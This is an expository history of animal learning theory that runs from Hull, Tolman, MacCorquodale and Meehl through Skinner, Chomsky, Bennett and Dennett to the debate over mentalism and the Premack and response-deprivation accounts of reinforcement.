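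Other experimenters did not always find latent learning. Paul Meehl and his colleague Kenneth MacCorquodale published a paper in 1951 called "A failure to find the Blodgett effect" (listed in the University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl*). So a good theory had to both allow for latent learning and predict when it would occur.

### A fragment of eating

Hull already separated learning from performance in 1943, when he held that a habit, however strong, produces no behaviour without a drive such as hunger. But he then had the size of a reward affect only learning, and experiments by Leo Crespi counted against this. Rats that had been running for 64 pellets ran less vigorously as soon as they got only 16. Habits never weaken in Hull's theory, so a weaker habit could not explain the change. In 1952 he therefore added a quantity called incentive motivation, or K, which grows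 with the size of the reward:

tendency to respond = drive × K × habit strength

He also dropped the idea that larger rewards build stronger habits. Any effective reinforcer now added the same amount to a habit's strength. A small reward, such as leaving the maze, could therefore build habits as fast as food did, but those habits would barely show in behavior while K was low.

This left the question of how food at the end of a maze could affect a rat that had not yet reached it. Hull had suggested a mechanism in the early 1930s, and Kenneth Spence, who led a similar research programme at the University of Iowa, developed it. A rat that eats in the goal box licks, chews and salivates. Some of this behaviour, such as a slight chewing movement, can happen without food. Through conditioning, the sight and smell of the goal box come to produce these movements. Other parts of the maze resemble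 the goal box, so they produce the same movements more weakly, and the rat begins to chew a little on its way to the food. Hull and Spence called this the fractional anticipatory goal response.

Like any movement, the chewing stimulates the animal's own body, and that stimulation can become a cue for running, just as a light can. Spence later treated the strength of the anticipatory response as the basis of K, so "incentive" needed to mean only this fragment of eating and its effects.

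Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten days in the maze have given a correct turn a habit strength of 0.5 and a wrong turn 0.4, with drive set at 1. If K is 0.1 before the rat has found food, the two tendencies are 0.05 and 0.04. If one meal raises K to 1, they become 0.5 and 0.4, and the gap between them is ten times as large. Hull assumed that the tendencies fluctuate at random from moment to moment, so a small gap would leave many errors and a larger one far fewer. This accounts for the sudden drop in errors on day 12 without any claim that the rat expected food.

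Whether Hull and Spence had removed expectancy or only renamed it depends on how literally they meant the chewing. If they meant actual jaw movements, they had removed it. A chewing movement is neither true nor false, and a rat that chews on its way to an empty box has made no mistake that matters to the theory. An experimenter could also test the theory easily, by recording jaw movements to see whether chewing comes before good runs and checking whether rats still run well when they can't chew.

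If the recordings showed no chewing, a defender could say that the fragment of eating occurs somewhere in the nervous system instead. The theory would then retain very little of eating beyond an unobserved state that past food produces, and that comes before the next food and makes the rat run towards it. Tolman could have accepted that as a description of an expectancy.

The monkey's behavior raises a similar difficulty. The anticipatory response to banana can explain why the monkey searched when it found lettuce only if that response differs from the response to lettuce. Perhaps it does, since animals chew the two foods differently. But the more closely the fragment has to match the particular food to come, the harder it is to distinguish its role from that of an expectancy.

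### Expectancy in a set of laws

Tolman had not said exactly how expectancies lead to action. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought his experiments were real "embarrassments" for theories like Hull's, but they were unimpressed by his own theory. Delmore reports that in 1954 they accused him of using metaphors such as maps "to bridge over some very serious axiomatic gaps". They had already begun to fill these gaps in a 1953 article, "Preliminary suggestions as to a formalization of expectancy theory", and they developed the theory in a long chapter on Tolman the following year.

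In their theory, an expectancy, written (S₁R₁S₂), has three parts: a situation S₁, a response R₁, and a stimulus S₂ that has followed that response in that situation. For a rat in a maze, these might be a junction, a right turn, and the alley beyond. A habit in Hull's theory links only the situation and the response.

MacCorquodale and Meehl then gave postulates for how expectancies change. An expectancy grows each time the sequence occurs, but by less as it gets stronger. If S₂ follows only a certain proportion of the time, the expectancy levels off at or below that proportion. If S₂ stops following, the expectancy weakens. Later prediction-error models use a similar pattern of growth. The expectancy grows faster if S₂ is valued, but it grows even if S₂ has no value.

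Their theory also needs a measure of value, which they called valence. The valence of food depends on how hungry the rat is and on the attachment it has formed to food. The tendency to make the response is then roughly

strength of expectancy × valence of S₂

A single turn in a maze rarely leads directly to food, so other postulates connect the steps. If a right turn leads to an alley, and the alley leads to the goal box, the rat can form an expectancy that links the right turn to the goal box. Once the goal box has value, that value affects the earlier turns too.

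The table applies this to the 1930 experiment. For simplicity, it treats a correct run as one response and assumes that each run closes a fifth of the gap between the expectancy's current strength and 1. Food gives the goal box a value of 1. These numbers are again invented, and they leave out the faster growth that a valued outcome would produce.

| Rats | Earlier runs | Expectancy | Value of goal box | Tendency to run correctly |
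|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always fed, day 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Always fed, day 12 | 11 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Switched, day 11, before eating | 10 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Switched, day 12 | 11 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Never fed, day 12 | 11 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

This gives the right pattern, but the zeros can't be exactly right, because unfed rats did run and made slightly fewer errors over time. MacCorquodale and Meehl would have to give the end of the maze some small value even without food. Hull also needed a small reward there, but he needed it to explain how the rats learned at all, whereas in the expectancy theory it only has to explain why they ran.

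By this time the two theories had become rather similar. Both multiply something learned by something that depends on the reward. They still differed on whether learning needs a reinforcer and whether what is learned includes the outcome. The second difference matters when a particular outcome loses its value, which is how experimenters later tested it.

These postulates do not refer to what it is like to expect food. Replacing "expectancy" with the letter E throughout would leave their predictions unchanged. E is whatever state grows when S₂ follows R₁ in S₁, weakens when S₂ no longer follows, and combines with the value of S₂ to make R₁ more likely. This defines expectancy by its place in a set of laws, much as physicists can define force by its place in the laws of motion.

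*A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning* (Lambert, 1956) took this approach further by rewriting much of Tolman's theory in symbolic logic. Critics had questioned whether latent learning could be deduced from the theory. If it could not, the latent learning experiments would not test the theory. Lambert showed that at least some of the results do follow. His primitive ideas, which he does not define in other terms, include "expectation" and "demand", and the postulates govern how he uses them.

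The mental words here are harmless if the deductions use only the postulates, though a critic could object that the words are undefined. The reference to S₂ is harder to remove. On day 12, the theorist must identify the state of the rat at the junction by S₂, a stimulus further along the maze that might not be there that day. In that respect the state resembles a belief about the maze, and it can be mistaken. The theory explains the resemblance by the rat's history, because S₂ is the kind of stimulus that has followed before, so the theorist doesn't have to start with the idea of a belief.

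Whether anything inside the rat corresponds to E is a separate question. MacCorquodale and Meehl had proposed useful terms for this in 1948, in a paper that *Meehl, Paul Everett* describes as an attempt to tidy up how psychologists relate theory to data. An intervening variable only summarises a relation between what the experimenter does and what the animal does, whereas a hypothetical construct is supposed to exist in the animal, and so could turn out not to exist.

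Delmore argues, contrary to what most later writers have assumed, that Tolman did not believe in real internal states, and quotes him in 1959 describing beliefs, expectancies and the rest as "merely an aid to thinking". If Tolman meant this, his expectancies were intervening variables. This protected him from the charge of inventing hidden entities inside the rat, but it also made it strange to say that an expectancy *causes* the rat to turn right, because a summary of the relation between ten unfed runs and a drop in errors cannot be one of the causes of the drop.

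### Skinner asks what explains the expectancy

Skinner had attacked explanations of this kind in a 1949 address, printed as *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (Skinner, 1950). He used "theory" narrowly, to mean an explanation of an observed fact by events that happen somewhere else, are described in different terms, and are measured, if at all, in different dimensions. Explaining a rat's pressing by a change in its synapses or its expectancies would be a theory in this sense.

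Skinner argued in 1950 that a psychologist who explains an animal's behaviour by saying that it expects food then faces "the task of accounting for expectancy". He thought this task was at least as complex as accounting for the behaviour, and probably harder, but that psychologists were likely to overlook it because they felt they already had an answer. His argument is mostly about how scientists spend their time, and he explicitly declined to argue that theories of expectancy could not be put in good scientific order. Dennett later reconstructed Skinner's hostility to mental terms as a worry about explanations that presuppose intelligence.

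Skinner had also considered expectancies defined purely by behaviour. He granted that they avoid the problems of observing a mental event and of explaining how it could cause a physical one. But he said such a theory still does not consist of statements about behaviour, and its postulates can never become facts. So MacCorquodale and Meehl's laws, which came three years later, would not have satisfied him.

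Skinner thought a better measure would make most theories unnecessary. Errors and running times change irregularly, so psychologists had said that the real learning happened smoothly somewhere else and that the animal's behaviour was "merely performance". Skinner called this a refuge from the data. The rate of a response such as pecking rises and falls smoothly in a single animal, and he thought psychologists who measured it would feel little need for expectancies.

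In one demonstration, nine pigeons each pecked at a yellow triangle more than 1,100 times in half an hour for occasional food. Skinner then changed the triangle to red and stopped the food. Pecking dropped at once and stayed low for fifteen minutes. When he brought back the yellow triangle, the birds immediately pecked fast again, then gradually slowed as no food came.

A follower of Tolman would say that the birds expected food from yellow and not from red. Skinner instead proposed that pecking without ever eating is a new situation for the bird, as a red triangle is, and that this novelty might explain why pecking dies away when food stops. If so, birds used to long gaps between meals should find the change less novel and keep pecking for longer. He tested this by varying the schedule of food. After a regular schedule of one reward a minute, a pigeon's pecking nearly stopped in just under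 two hours. After an irregular schedule with the same average, another pigeon's pecking took about eight hours to die away. Skinner attributed much of this difference to the first bird having learned that fast pecking tends to come just before food, which the second bird could not learn from the irregular schedule.

This is good evidence that a psychologist can do productive research without talking about expectancies. But an expectancy theorist could derive some of the same results, so it isn't evidence that expectancies are useless. For example, a bird used to long, unpredictable gaps without food has less reason to stop expecting it after ten minutes.

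Skinner's charge about learning and performance is harder to apply to latent learning. Tolman and Honzik appealed to hidden learning to explain why one group of rats made far fewer errors than another when both had eaten in the maze only once, not to make up for an untidy measure. Skinner defined learning as a change in the probability of a response. By that definition, the rats that had run without food had learned little by day 10, yet food affected them very differently from rats that were new to the maze. Skinner could describe this by saying that unfed runs change how much effect a later reinforcement has. That is a good law about things an experimenter can control, but it would have to be discovered separately for each such arrangement.

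The obvious reply to Skinner is that an unfinished explanation can still be used to make predictions. Gregor Mendel predicted the proportions of tall and short pea plants from hereditary factors without knowing what the factors were made of. The factors still needed explaining, but that was no reason to stop using them. Similarly, MacCorquodale and Meehl could work out what rats should do in a new maze without settling what an expectancy consists of.

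Latent learning gives this reply only limited support. Blodgett had found it in 1929, before Tolman's book and more than twenty years before the postulates, so deriving it in 1953 was not a prediction. An adjustable theory can usually fit results that are already known, and Hull's could fit this one with K.

A better test changes the value of a place without letting the rat practise the route. Suppose a rat explores a T-maze with a different box at each end and no food in either. The experimenter then carries it to the right-hand box, feeds it there, and puts it back at the start. If the rat expects a right turn to lead to that box, it should turn right. Food has never followed a right turn, so the law of effect does not predict this preference. John Seward ran an experiment of this kind in 1949, and most of his rats turned towards the box where they had just eaten.

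A defender of Hull could still try to explain this with the anticipatory goal response. But the rat cannot see either box from the junction, so something about turning right has to set off the chewing before the rat turns. That something must connect the turn with the box it leads to, and MacCorquodale and Meehl called this connection an expectancy. Skinner was right that how a rat acquires an expectancy still has to be explained, but without the expectancy we cannot predict which way the rat will turn.

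## 1959 to 1978: Philosophers on purpose, meaning and presupposed rationality

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner proposed to explain what people say in much the same way as a rat's lever pressing, by the stimuli around them, what they have recently gone without, and what followed similar remarks in the past. Most of the philosophers and linguists who criticised him over the next twenty years doubted that his terms kept their meaning outside the laboratory, though they did not dispute the experiments on rats. Some also doubted that anyone could explain behaviour without mentioning purposes.

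### Reinforcement outside the laboratory

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) accepted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in lever-pressing experiments. He argued that, with those meanings, the words apply to almost nothing that people say. If Skinner stretches the meanings to cover speech, Chomsky argued, the words become no more scientific than everyday words such as "want" and "believe", and usually less clear.

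Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner held that subtle properties of the painting control this response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or mentioned last summer's camping trip. Skinner could name a controlling property for each remark, but only after hearing it, so he could not use the property to predict the remark. In the rat's chamber, by contrast, the experimenter turns on the light first and then sees whether the rat presses the lever.

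The term "reinforcement" had the same problem. Skinner wrote that a child who imitates the sound of an aeroplane automatically reinforces its own behaviour, and that a writer's reinforcement may come from readers centuries later. But a food pellet can strengthen a rat's lever-pressing only after it reaches the rat, so readers who are not yet born can't strengthen a living writer's behaviour. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a cover term for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and "X wishes that Y were the case", and that it hid the differences between them.

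Chomsky also mocked Skinner's use of "strength". Skinner described confirming a scientific statement as increasing its strength. Taken literally, Chomsky wrote, this would allow someone to confirm a theory by pointing machine guns at a large crowd instructed to shout it. Skinner obviously meant that evidence makes a theory more reasonable to believe, but he was trying to replace phrases like "reasonable to believe".

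Chomsky also called the law of effect a tautology, given Skinner's definition of a reinforcer. Meehl had already shown how to avoid the tautology, by requiring that a reinforcer for one response also strengthen others. The same requirement makes some of Skinner's looser examples testable. An experimenter could play aeroplane noises whenever a child presses a button and see whether the child presses it more often. In the example of the writer reinforced by future readers, a defender of Skinner would have to replace those readers with something that had already happened, such as praise for an earlier book, and then show that praise strengthens other responses too.

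Some of the animal evidence in Chomsky's review counts against other theories of reinforcement more than Skinner's. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. This is hard to explain if all reinforcers reduce a drive, unless one assumes a drive to look out of windows. But Skinner rejected drive reduction, as Chomsky noted, and could call the view from the window a reinforcer.

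The evidence about children is more damaging to Skinner's view that they learn to speak because other people carefully reinforce their attempts. Chomsky replied that a young child of immigrants may pick up a second language in the street very quickly, while the parents fail to master its subtleties despite strong motivation and constant practice. Other children's reactions might reinforce the child's speech, but people react to the parents' speech too. So reactions alone don't seem to explain the difference, and the learner must also contribute something.

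Skinner never replied. In a passage posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he admits that he was "shirking a responsibility" and says he is glad that Kenneth MacCorquodale answered. MacCorquodale, who had set out the laws of expectancy with Meehl, treated *Verbal Behavior* in his 1970 reply as the hypothesis that the laws psychologists had found in animal experiments also govern speech. He thought this was plausible, though largely untested, and he denied that Skinner's terms were paraphrases of everyday mental words. In his view, a stimulus controls a remark only in combination with other variables. If a visitor has just asked which school a painting belongs to, "Dutch" becomes likely and a remark about the camping trip does not.

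This is a reasonable answer to the painting example, because an observer can note both the painting and the question before anyone speaks. It doesn't address the example of the writer's future readers. Skinner's followers would also have to identify the relevant variables in advance for ordinary conversation, which is a great deal of work. Where they can't, Chomsky seems right that we learn no more from "reinforcing" than from "wanted" or "liked".

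### Behaviour that occurs because a goal requires it

In 1964 the philosopher Charles Taylor defended teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by the result it tends to bring about. On his account, a rat turns right because its goal is food and, as things stand, it has to turn right to get it. This explanation appeals to a fact about the present, so it does not imply that future food causes the turn.

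Taylor argued that stimulus-response theorists relied on explanations of this kind without admitting it. If a rat reaches food by a route it has never used before, a theorist who says it is repeating an old response has to group together movements that may have nothing in common except that they lead to food. Grouping movements by their effect is harmless in itself, and lever presses are grouped this way too. But the theorist also has to explain why the rat picked the movement that works in the new circumstances, and Taylor thought that explanation relied on purpose.

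Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, turned Taylor's idea into a formula. Let G be a possible goal, such as eating, and *a* an act. An animal is *a*/G if it is so built and so situated that doing *a* soon would bring about G shortly afterwards. A rat at a junction with food down the right-hand alley is "turn right/eat". As a first attempt, an animal has G as a goal if

*for any act* a *that it can perform, whenever it is* a*/G, it does* a.

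No real animal meets this condition. Bennett pointed out that he could arrange to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. It would then be *a*/G for this odd performance, but it wouldn't perform, because it would have no information about the arrangement. He therefore changed the formula:

*for any act* a *that it can perform, whenever it registers that it is* a*/G, it does* a.

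Bennett treated belief as one kind of registration. A critic could object that "registers" is already a mental word, since an animal can presumably register something that isn't so. Bennett (1993) dealt with such mistakes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* by imagining an animal that catches flies but sometimes swallows a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. To the animal's senses, this situation is similar to others in which the same movement would have brought food. An observer can find out which things are similar for an animal by testing which ones it treats alike or can learn to tell apart, and so can describe the mistake without first assuming that the animal has beliefs.

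Bennett thought that a creature's behaviour could get it food without the creature having food as a goal. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One chemical and one kind of movement cover every case, so Bennett would not say that it wants food. Now suppose that an animal reacts to many smells, sights and sounds, and that it digs, climbs or chases, depending on which would get it food. Any physical description that fits all these episodes may also fit behaviour unrelated to food. We can group them by saying that the animal does what will get it food, and this allows predictions that no single physical generalisation does.

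Under Bennett's unity condition, we may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if doing so unites episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. A thermostat that closes a switch below 65 degrees appears to fail this condition. A rat that presses one lever in one chamber might fail it too, because a simple link between the sight of the lever and a movement could account for everything the rat does. Bennett added that it doesn't matter whether such a link is inborn or learned. To find out whether the rat has a goal, we have to change the signs of food and the movements needed to get it, and see whether the rat adapts. Experimenters later devised more exact tests for desire in animals.

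The unity condition concerns the pattern of an animal's behaviour, whatever its origin. In 1972 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an analysis that depends on why the behaviour occurs. An animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. This rules out lucky accidents. A sleeping cat might roll off a shelf and catch a mouse by landing on it, but it didn't roll because rolling tends to catch mice. Wright thought empiricists could accept this analysis, since scientists routinely test claims about why things happen.

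Behaviour can meet Wright's condition through its history. A rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food, so its pressing occurs because of what pressing tends to bring about. Classically conditioned behaviour doesn't meet the condition, since a dog comes to salivate at a bell regardless of what salivating brings about. In 1976 the philosopher Jon Ringen used this kind of analysis to defend Skinner's claim that operant behaviour is the field of purpose. He thought that Skinner had his own theory of purposive behaviour, and that Taylor was wrong to call all behaviourist research mechanistic. But he considered the support for Skinner's claim fairly limited.

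A history of reinforcement can give behaviour a purpose, but some behaviour seems purposive without one. Seward's rats mostly turned towards the box where they had just eaten, although food had never followed that turn. They satisfy Bennett's formula if they registered which way the box was, but no history of rewarded turns explains their choice. A history of reinforcement does explain why a rat keeps pressing for a while after someone unplugs the pellet dispenser. Taylor's original condition does not explain this, because pressing no longer gets the rat any food, and Bennett needs the word "registers" to cover it.

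### Tom's bus ride and the little man

In *Brainstorms*, first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) argues that Skinner had a good reason to distrust mental terms but never quite stated it. In the essay "Skinner Skinned", he examines the reasons Skinner did give, such as that mental events are private, internal or only inferred, and finds that Skinner elsewhere treated each of these features as harmless. Skinner wrote, for example, that the skin "is not that important as a boundary", and he accepted that scientists often talk about things they can't see.

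Skinner also complained that mental explanations are too easy to invent. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Similarly, someone could say that Tom is on the uptown bus because he has a special affinity for uptown buses. It is more informative to say that Tom wants to go to the department store Macy's and believes it is uptown. This also lets us predict that he would probably get off if he learned that Macy's was downtown.

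One could explain Tom's bus ride by saying that he wanted to go to Macy's and believed it was uptown. But a person can have that want and that belief and still fail to put them together, so anyone who gives this explanation also assumes that Tom is rational enough to do so. Because the explanation relies on Tom's rationality, it can't account for even part of it. Dennett considers this the correct part of Skinner's objection.

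Dennett argues that psychologists who use mental words take for granted the intelligence they are supposed to explain. They rely on something like a homunculus, a little man inside the head, even if they never mention one. Skinner came closest to this argument when he described an animated television programme about the brain. In the programme, something pricks a man's finger, and a little man inside his brain wakes up, sees flashes on a screen and pulls a lever that withdraws the finger. Skinner remarked that the programme's makers would presumably need another film to explain what the little man does, and then another.

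This argument rules out less than Skinner wanted. Beliefs and desires can still explain why Tom took the uptown bus and not the downtown one, but they can't explain how he manages to act sensibly at all. Dennett concludes that psychologists may use beliefs and desires provisionally but can't stop there. For example, they can say what a store of beliefs would have to do, then look for a mechanism that does it.

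Dennett's favourite example is a chess-playing computer. Someone might predict that it will advance a pawn because it wants to capture a bishop and believes its opponent won't trade a queen for a knight. Asked why the computer moved its knight, its designer might say it recognised that the opponent couldn't counterattack without losing a rook. That explains why the move made sense, but not how a machine can recognise anything. In this case, though, the designer can repay what Dennett calls an intelligence loan by describing, without mentioning recognition, the program and the circuits that run it.

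Dennett argues that describing the circuits does not prove the computer never recognised anything. To think it does is to confuse explaining something with explaining it away. Describing a mechanism can sometimes explain intelligence away. The wasp *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. People who see this stop crediting the wasp with foresight.

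Dennett thinks we change our minds about the wasp because her routine is simple, not because she has a mechanism. Skinner used to show students a pigeon learning to turn in a clockwise circle. They said that it hoped for food, and he then gave them his simpler explanation. Dennett suggests that if Skinner had needed hundreds of pages on complex inner mechanisms, the students would have concluded that the pigeon really was pretty smart. This agrees with Bennett's unity condition, under which a simple link between stimulus and movement makes talk of wants unnecessary.

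Skinner's explanations were least successful with new behaviour. Suppose a man who has never been robbed hands his wallet to a robber with a gun. Nothing has ever reinforced this response, and when people threatened him in the past, apologising may have been what worked. Skinner would have to say that some of the man's earlier experiences were similar to this one in the relevant way. Dennett objects that Skinner has no record of these experiences and assumes them only because his theory requires them. Many different histories could have led the man to hand over his wallet. According to Dennett, they would all have taught him the same fact, perhaps that it is safest to give an armed person what he asks for. Skinner couldn't say this without using the mental terms he rejected. Chomsky's complaint about the painting also applies here, except that Skinner is now relying on an unknown past experience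 rather than an unknown property.

Dennett also imagines two chess programs that adjust themselves as they play each other all night, with nobody recording the games. In the morning, someone who assumes that each program will choose good moves can predict its play about as well as a human stranger's. A psychologist who relies on the history of rewarded moves has no data to predict from. The example favours Dennett because the programs have become good at chess. If one had picked up a habit of losing its queen early, a record of its games would be more useful than the assumption that it plays well. But people often deal with creatures whose history they don't know, and it helps to know what those creatures are good at.

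### Selection as an explanation of intelligence

If psychologists can't explain intelligence by assuming it, they need another starting point. In "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", Dennett argues that the law of effect provides one, because it can explain intelligence much as natural selection explains why living things look designed. An animal's responses to a situation vary more or less arbitrarily, and only those with the right consequences last. Thorndike's cats could learn to open a door this way without the cat, any part of it, or anyone else understanding how the latch worked.

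An animal that learns only this way has to try everything out, which is slow and sometimes fatal. People, and apparently monkeys, can work some things out in advance. Dennett tells a speculative story about evolution to explain how.

Dennett's account starts with creatures whose behaviour is fixed at birth. Later, some creatures are born with behaviour that can change, and with reinforcers, which Dennett here takes to be events inside the creature that make the connections they act on more likely to recur. Mutation produces many different reinforcers. A creature reinforced by the normal effects of food would do better than one reinforced by injury, which would not last long. Eventually some of these creatures also have an "inner environment", a part of the brain that reacts to possible ways of behaving before the creature tries them, and makes some more likely than others. If its reactions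 roughly match what the outside world would do, the creature can discard a bad idea without the risk of trying it. Dennett quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that such an arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The inner environment might also change with experience, so that the creature gets better at learning.

This could account for Seward's rats. After a rat has eaten in the right-hand box, its inner environment would have to favour a right turn over a left one. To do that, it would need a record of which turn leads to which box, which is more or less an expectancy. Dennett therefore keeps expectancies but makes them part of a mechanism. He also still has to explain how the rat formed the correct expectancy, since it had found no food in either box while exploring.

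Programmers had already built systems like this. In a method they call generate-and-test, one part of a program proposes solutions and another accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. Dennett also describes how they design such programs by dividing a difficult task among imaginary workers, each with its own purposes and information, and then dividing each worker's task among less clever ones. In the end a worker only has to do something like pick the larger of two numbers, and a simple machine can replace it. These workers are homunculi too, but they don't lead to an endless series of films, because each is less intelligent than the one it helps to explain.

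Dennett goes further and claims that all genuine learning must involve generate-and-test. A learner acquires a new design, and the information that picks out this design has to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies it, the system hasn't learned. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system has only gone through a built-in stage. So something the old design did not determine must contribute to the new one, whether it comes from inside or outside the system. For the result to be better than chance, the old design must be able to reject bad contributions.

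Dennett admits that this argument is intuitive and sketchy, and it seems to make a better case that selection *can* explain intelligence without assuming it than that nothing else could. A program that fits a straight line to some points can calculate the best slope directly, without proposing and rejecting other slopes. The program's design didn't determine where the points would be, yet the result is better than chance. Dennett could reply that the calculation selects from whatever data happen to arrive. But then almost any useful response to data would count as selection, and the comparison with the law of effect would have little content.

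### Whether the criterion is a goal

The part of the system that accepts good ideas and rejects bad ones need not be a little man with a goal, though it may look like one. Natural selection has no such figure. Some creatures leave more descendants than others, and nothing has to prefer this outcome. Reinforcers in Dennett's story don't require a goal either, because an event can strengthen behaviour even if the behaviour is bad for the animal. Similarly, the owner of a coin-sorting machine may want to keep out foreign coins, but the machine needs only a balance that drops coins of the wrong weight into a different tray.

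The inner environment is a harder case. Dennett introduces it without mental terms, as any internal region that can affect and respond to features of the brain's possible controls on behaviour. Because it is a mechanism, it can sort these controls only by their physical features, so it will help the animal only if those features usually go with a useful role in guiding behaviour. Where they do, Dennett is willing to say that the states have meaning or content, as an accurate map does.

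Bennett's unity condition suggests when we should also speak of a goal. Suppose the inner environment accepts a plan to dig on one occasion and a plan to climb on another, and all the accepted plans have in common is that they would lead to food. We would then have to mention food to state the criterion, and it would be reasonable to call getting food a goal. This would be circular only if we had no other account of how plans get accepted, such as the physical description the designer can give of the chess computer.

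In 1981 Skinner published his general account of selection, "Selection by Consequences". Leising and Stahlman, in *Toward a Selectionist Future in Comparative Cognition*, summarise it as selection at three levels: natural selection acts on species, reinforcement acts on an individual's behaviour, and some behaviour spreads from one individual to another. Skinner thought that selection at these levels could explain behaviour without a separate realm of cognition that precedes and causes it.

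So Skinner and Dennett agreed on the kind of explanation they wanted, but they disagreed about thinking. Skinner counted thinking as hidden behaviour that itself needed explaining. Leising and Stahlman, who share this view, add that hidden behaviour has no direct effect on the surroundings, so consequences can select it only indirectly. Dennett's inner environment would select ideas directly, and thinking would help explain what an animal does next because the animal acts on the ideas that survive.

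### A proposal to make peace with mental terms

In 2019 José Burgos and Peter Killeen, two behaviourists who study conditioning, urged their colleagues to stop opposing mentalism, the explanation of behaviour by mental states. They argued that the usual objections fail and that a mentalist need not believe in a non-physical mind.

Moore (2013), a firm opponent of mentalism, had already accepted that mentalists need not believe in non-physical minds. *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It* defines mentalism as explaining behaviour by causes from a dimension other than the one in which behaviour takes place. Moore applies the word to many people who think these causes are entirely physical, and even to behaviourists in Hull's tradition, who put unobserved steps between stimulus and response. His objection therefore can't be only that mentalists believe in non-physical minds. He also quotes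 Skinner's 1987 complaint that cognitive science is "premature neurology", meaning that it guesses at internal processes before anyone can observe them.

Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, argued that behaviourists themselves need mental terms. He accepted that they could predict and influence behaviour, but wrote that when they interpret everyday life, they either use words such as "believe" or assume that a learning history they cannot obtain would explain what they see. His example is Oedipus, who intentionally married Jocasta but did not intentionally marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. A record of events shows only one marriage, so, as with the rat that knew nothing about Maria, we have to mention what Oedipus believed.

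Leising and Stahlman give a recent behaviourist answer to this kind of argument. They accept mental terms as labels that can help scientists communicate, but not as names for causes. They quote the psychologist Russell Church, who studied how rats time intervals. Church first used "internal clock" as a metaphor, but began to believe that the clock existed after he found out some of its properties. Leising and Stahlman object that nobody observes such things apart from the behaviour they are supposed to cause, so the explanation is circular. They prefer to ask under what conditions an animal behaves like a clock.

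Critics had made almost the same objection to reinforcers, and Meehl had answered it by predicting a reinforcer's effect on one response from its effect on another. Church could defend his clock in the same way. If he estimates the clock's speed from one task, he can predict how a rat will time its responses in a different task, and that prediction could be wrong. A behaviourist who accepts this defence for reinforcers needs another reason to reject it for clocks and expectancies.

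Leising and Stahlman's further reason is that a complete account of the conditions an animal has lived under, and how they affected its behaviour, would make any other explanation unnecessary. Perhaps it would, but nobody has such an account of the man who hands over his wallet or of the chess programs after their night of unrecorded games. We can still predict what they will do from what they seem to want and know.

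## 1959 to 2019: Reinforcement as a relation between activities

Skinner's test identifies a reinforcer only by trying it out. David Premack, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, thought experimenters could predict the result by first watching what an animal does when free to choose. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), he called his proposal a generalisation, not a theory, because it refers only to measurable properties of behaviour. He hoped it would help psychologists judge whether they needed concepts of motivation.

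Premack's proposal is about activities. What reinforces a rat's running is drinking, and the water matters because it makes drinking possible. The experimenter first gives the rat free access to a running wheel and a water spout and records how long it spends on each. Premack treated the share of time as the probability of the activity. His rule was:

*Of any two activities, the more probable one will reinforce the less probable one.*

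Texas Wesleyan University's *A Closer Look at Reinforcement* describes a rat that, when free to choose, spends about 17% of its time drinking and 10% running. It will run more if it has to run to drink. If drinking instead forces it to run afterwards, it will drink less, so running can punish drinking as well as be reinforced by it.

### Running to drink and drinking to run

In 1962 Premack reversed the reinforcement relation between drinking and running in the same rats. When they were short of water, they drank more than they ran in free sessions, and they would run more to get a drink. When they were not short of water, running was the more probable activity, and according to Tufts University's *The economics of reinforcement*, they drank more to get a chance to run. The second result is more surprising, because the rats drank extra water without being thirsty.

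Premack's rule avoids circularity because the experimenter measures the probabilities before making either activity depend on the other. The claim that drinking reinforced running because it was the more probable activity could therefore have been false. The rule also makes "reinforcer" a relational term, like "taller than". Drinking is a reinforcer for running on a day when the rat drinks more than it runs, and there is no further question of whether drinking is a reinforcer in itself.

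Meehl could reconcile this with his Weak Law, that whatever reinforces one response will reinforce any other the animal can learn. His laws included the feeding schedule, so he could accept that drinking reinforces only in thirsty rats. Premack's experiment with monkeys is harder to reconcile with the law. He measured how much each monkey handled several objects, and found that the chance to handle a moderately popular object reinforced handling the least popular one but not the most popular one. The monkey had not become hungrier or thirstier in between. However, most of the support came from a single monkey.

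### When sums reinforce drawing

Premack also found cases in which his rule did not seem to be enough. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, describe thirsty rats that did not run more when drinking often happened to follow running. The rats also did not run more when Premack made drinking depend on running, but on terms that let them keep the proportion of running to drinking they had chosen freely. They ran more only when the terms would otherwise have reduced their drinking.

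William Timberlake and James Allison made this the central condition in 1974. They called it response deprivation. An activity reinforces another when

required amount of the other activity ÷ amount of access earned > free amount of the other activity ÷ free amount of the reinforcing activity.

Suppose a child draws for 20 minutes and does sums for 10 when free to do either. A teacher then allows 2 minutes of sums for every 10 minutes of drawing. The required ratio of drawing to sums is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, and the free ratio is 20 ÷ 10 = 2. Because the required ratio is higher, access to sums should make the child draw more. Premack's rule rules out this effect, because drawing is twice as probable as sums.

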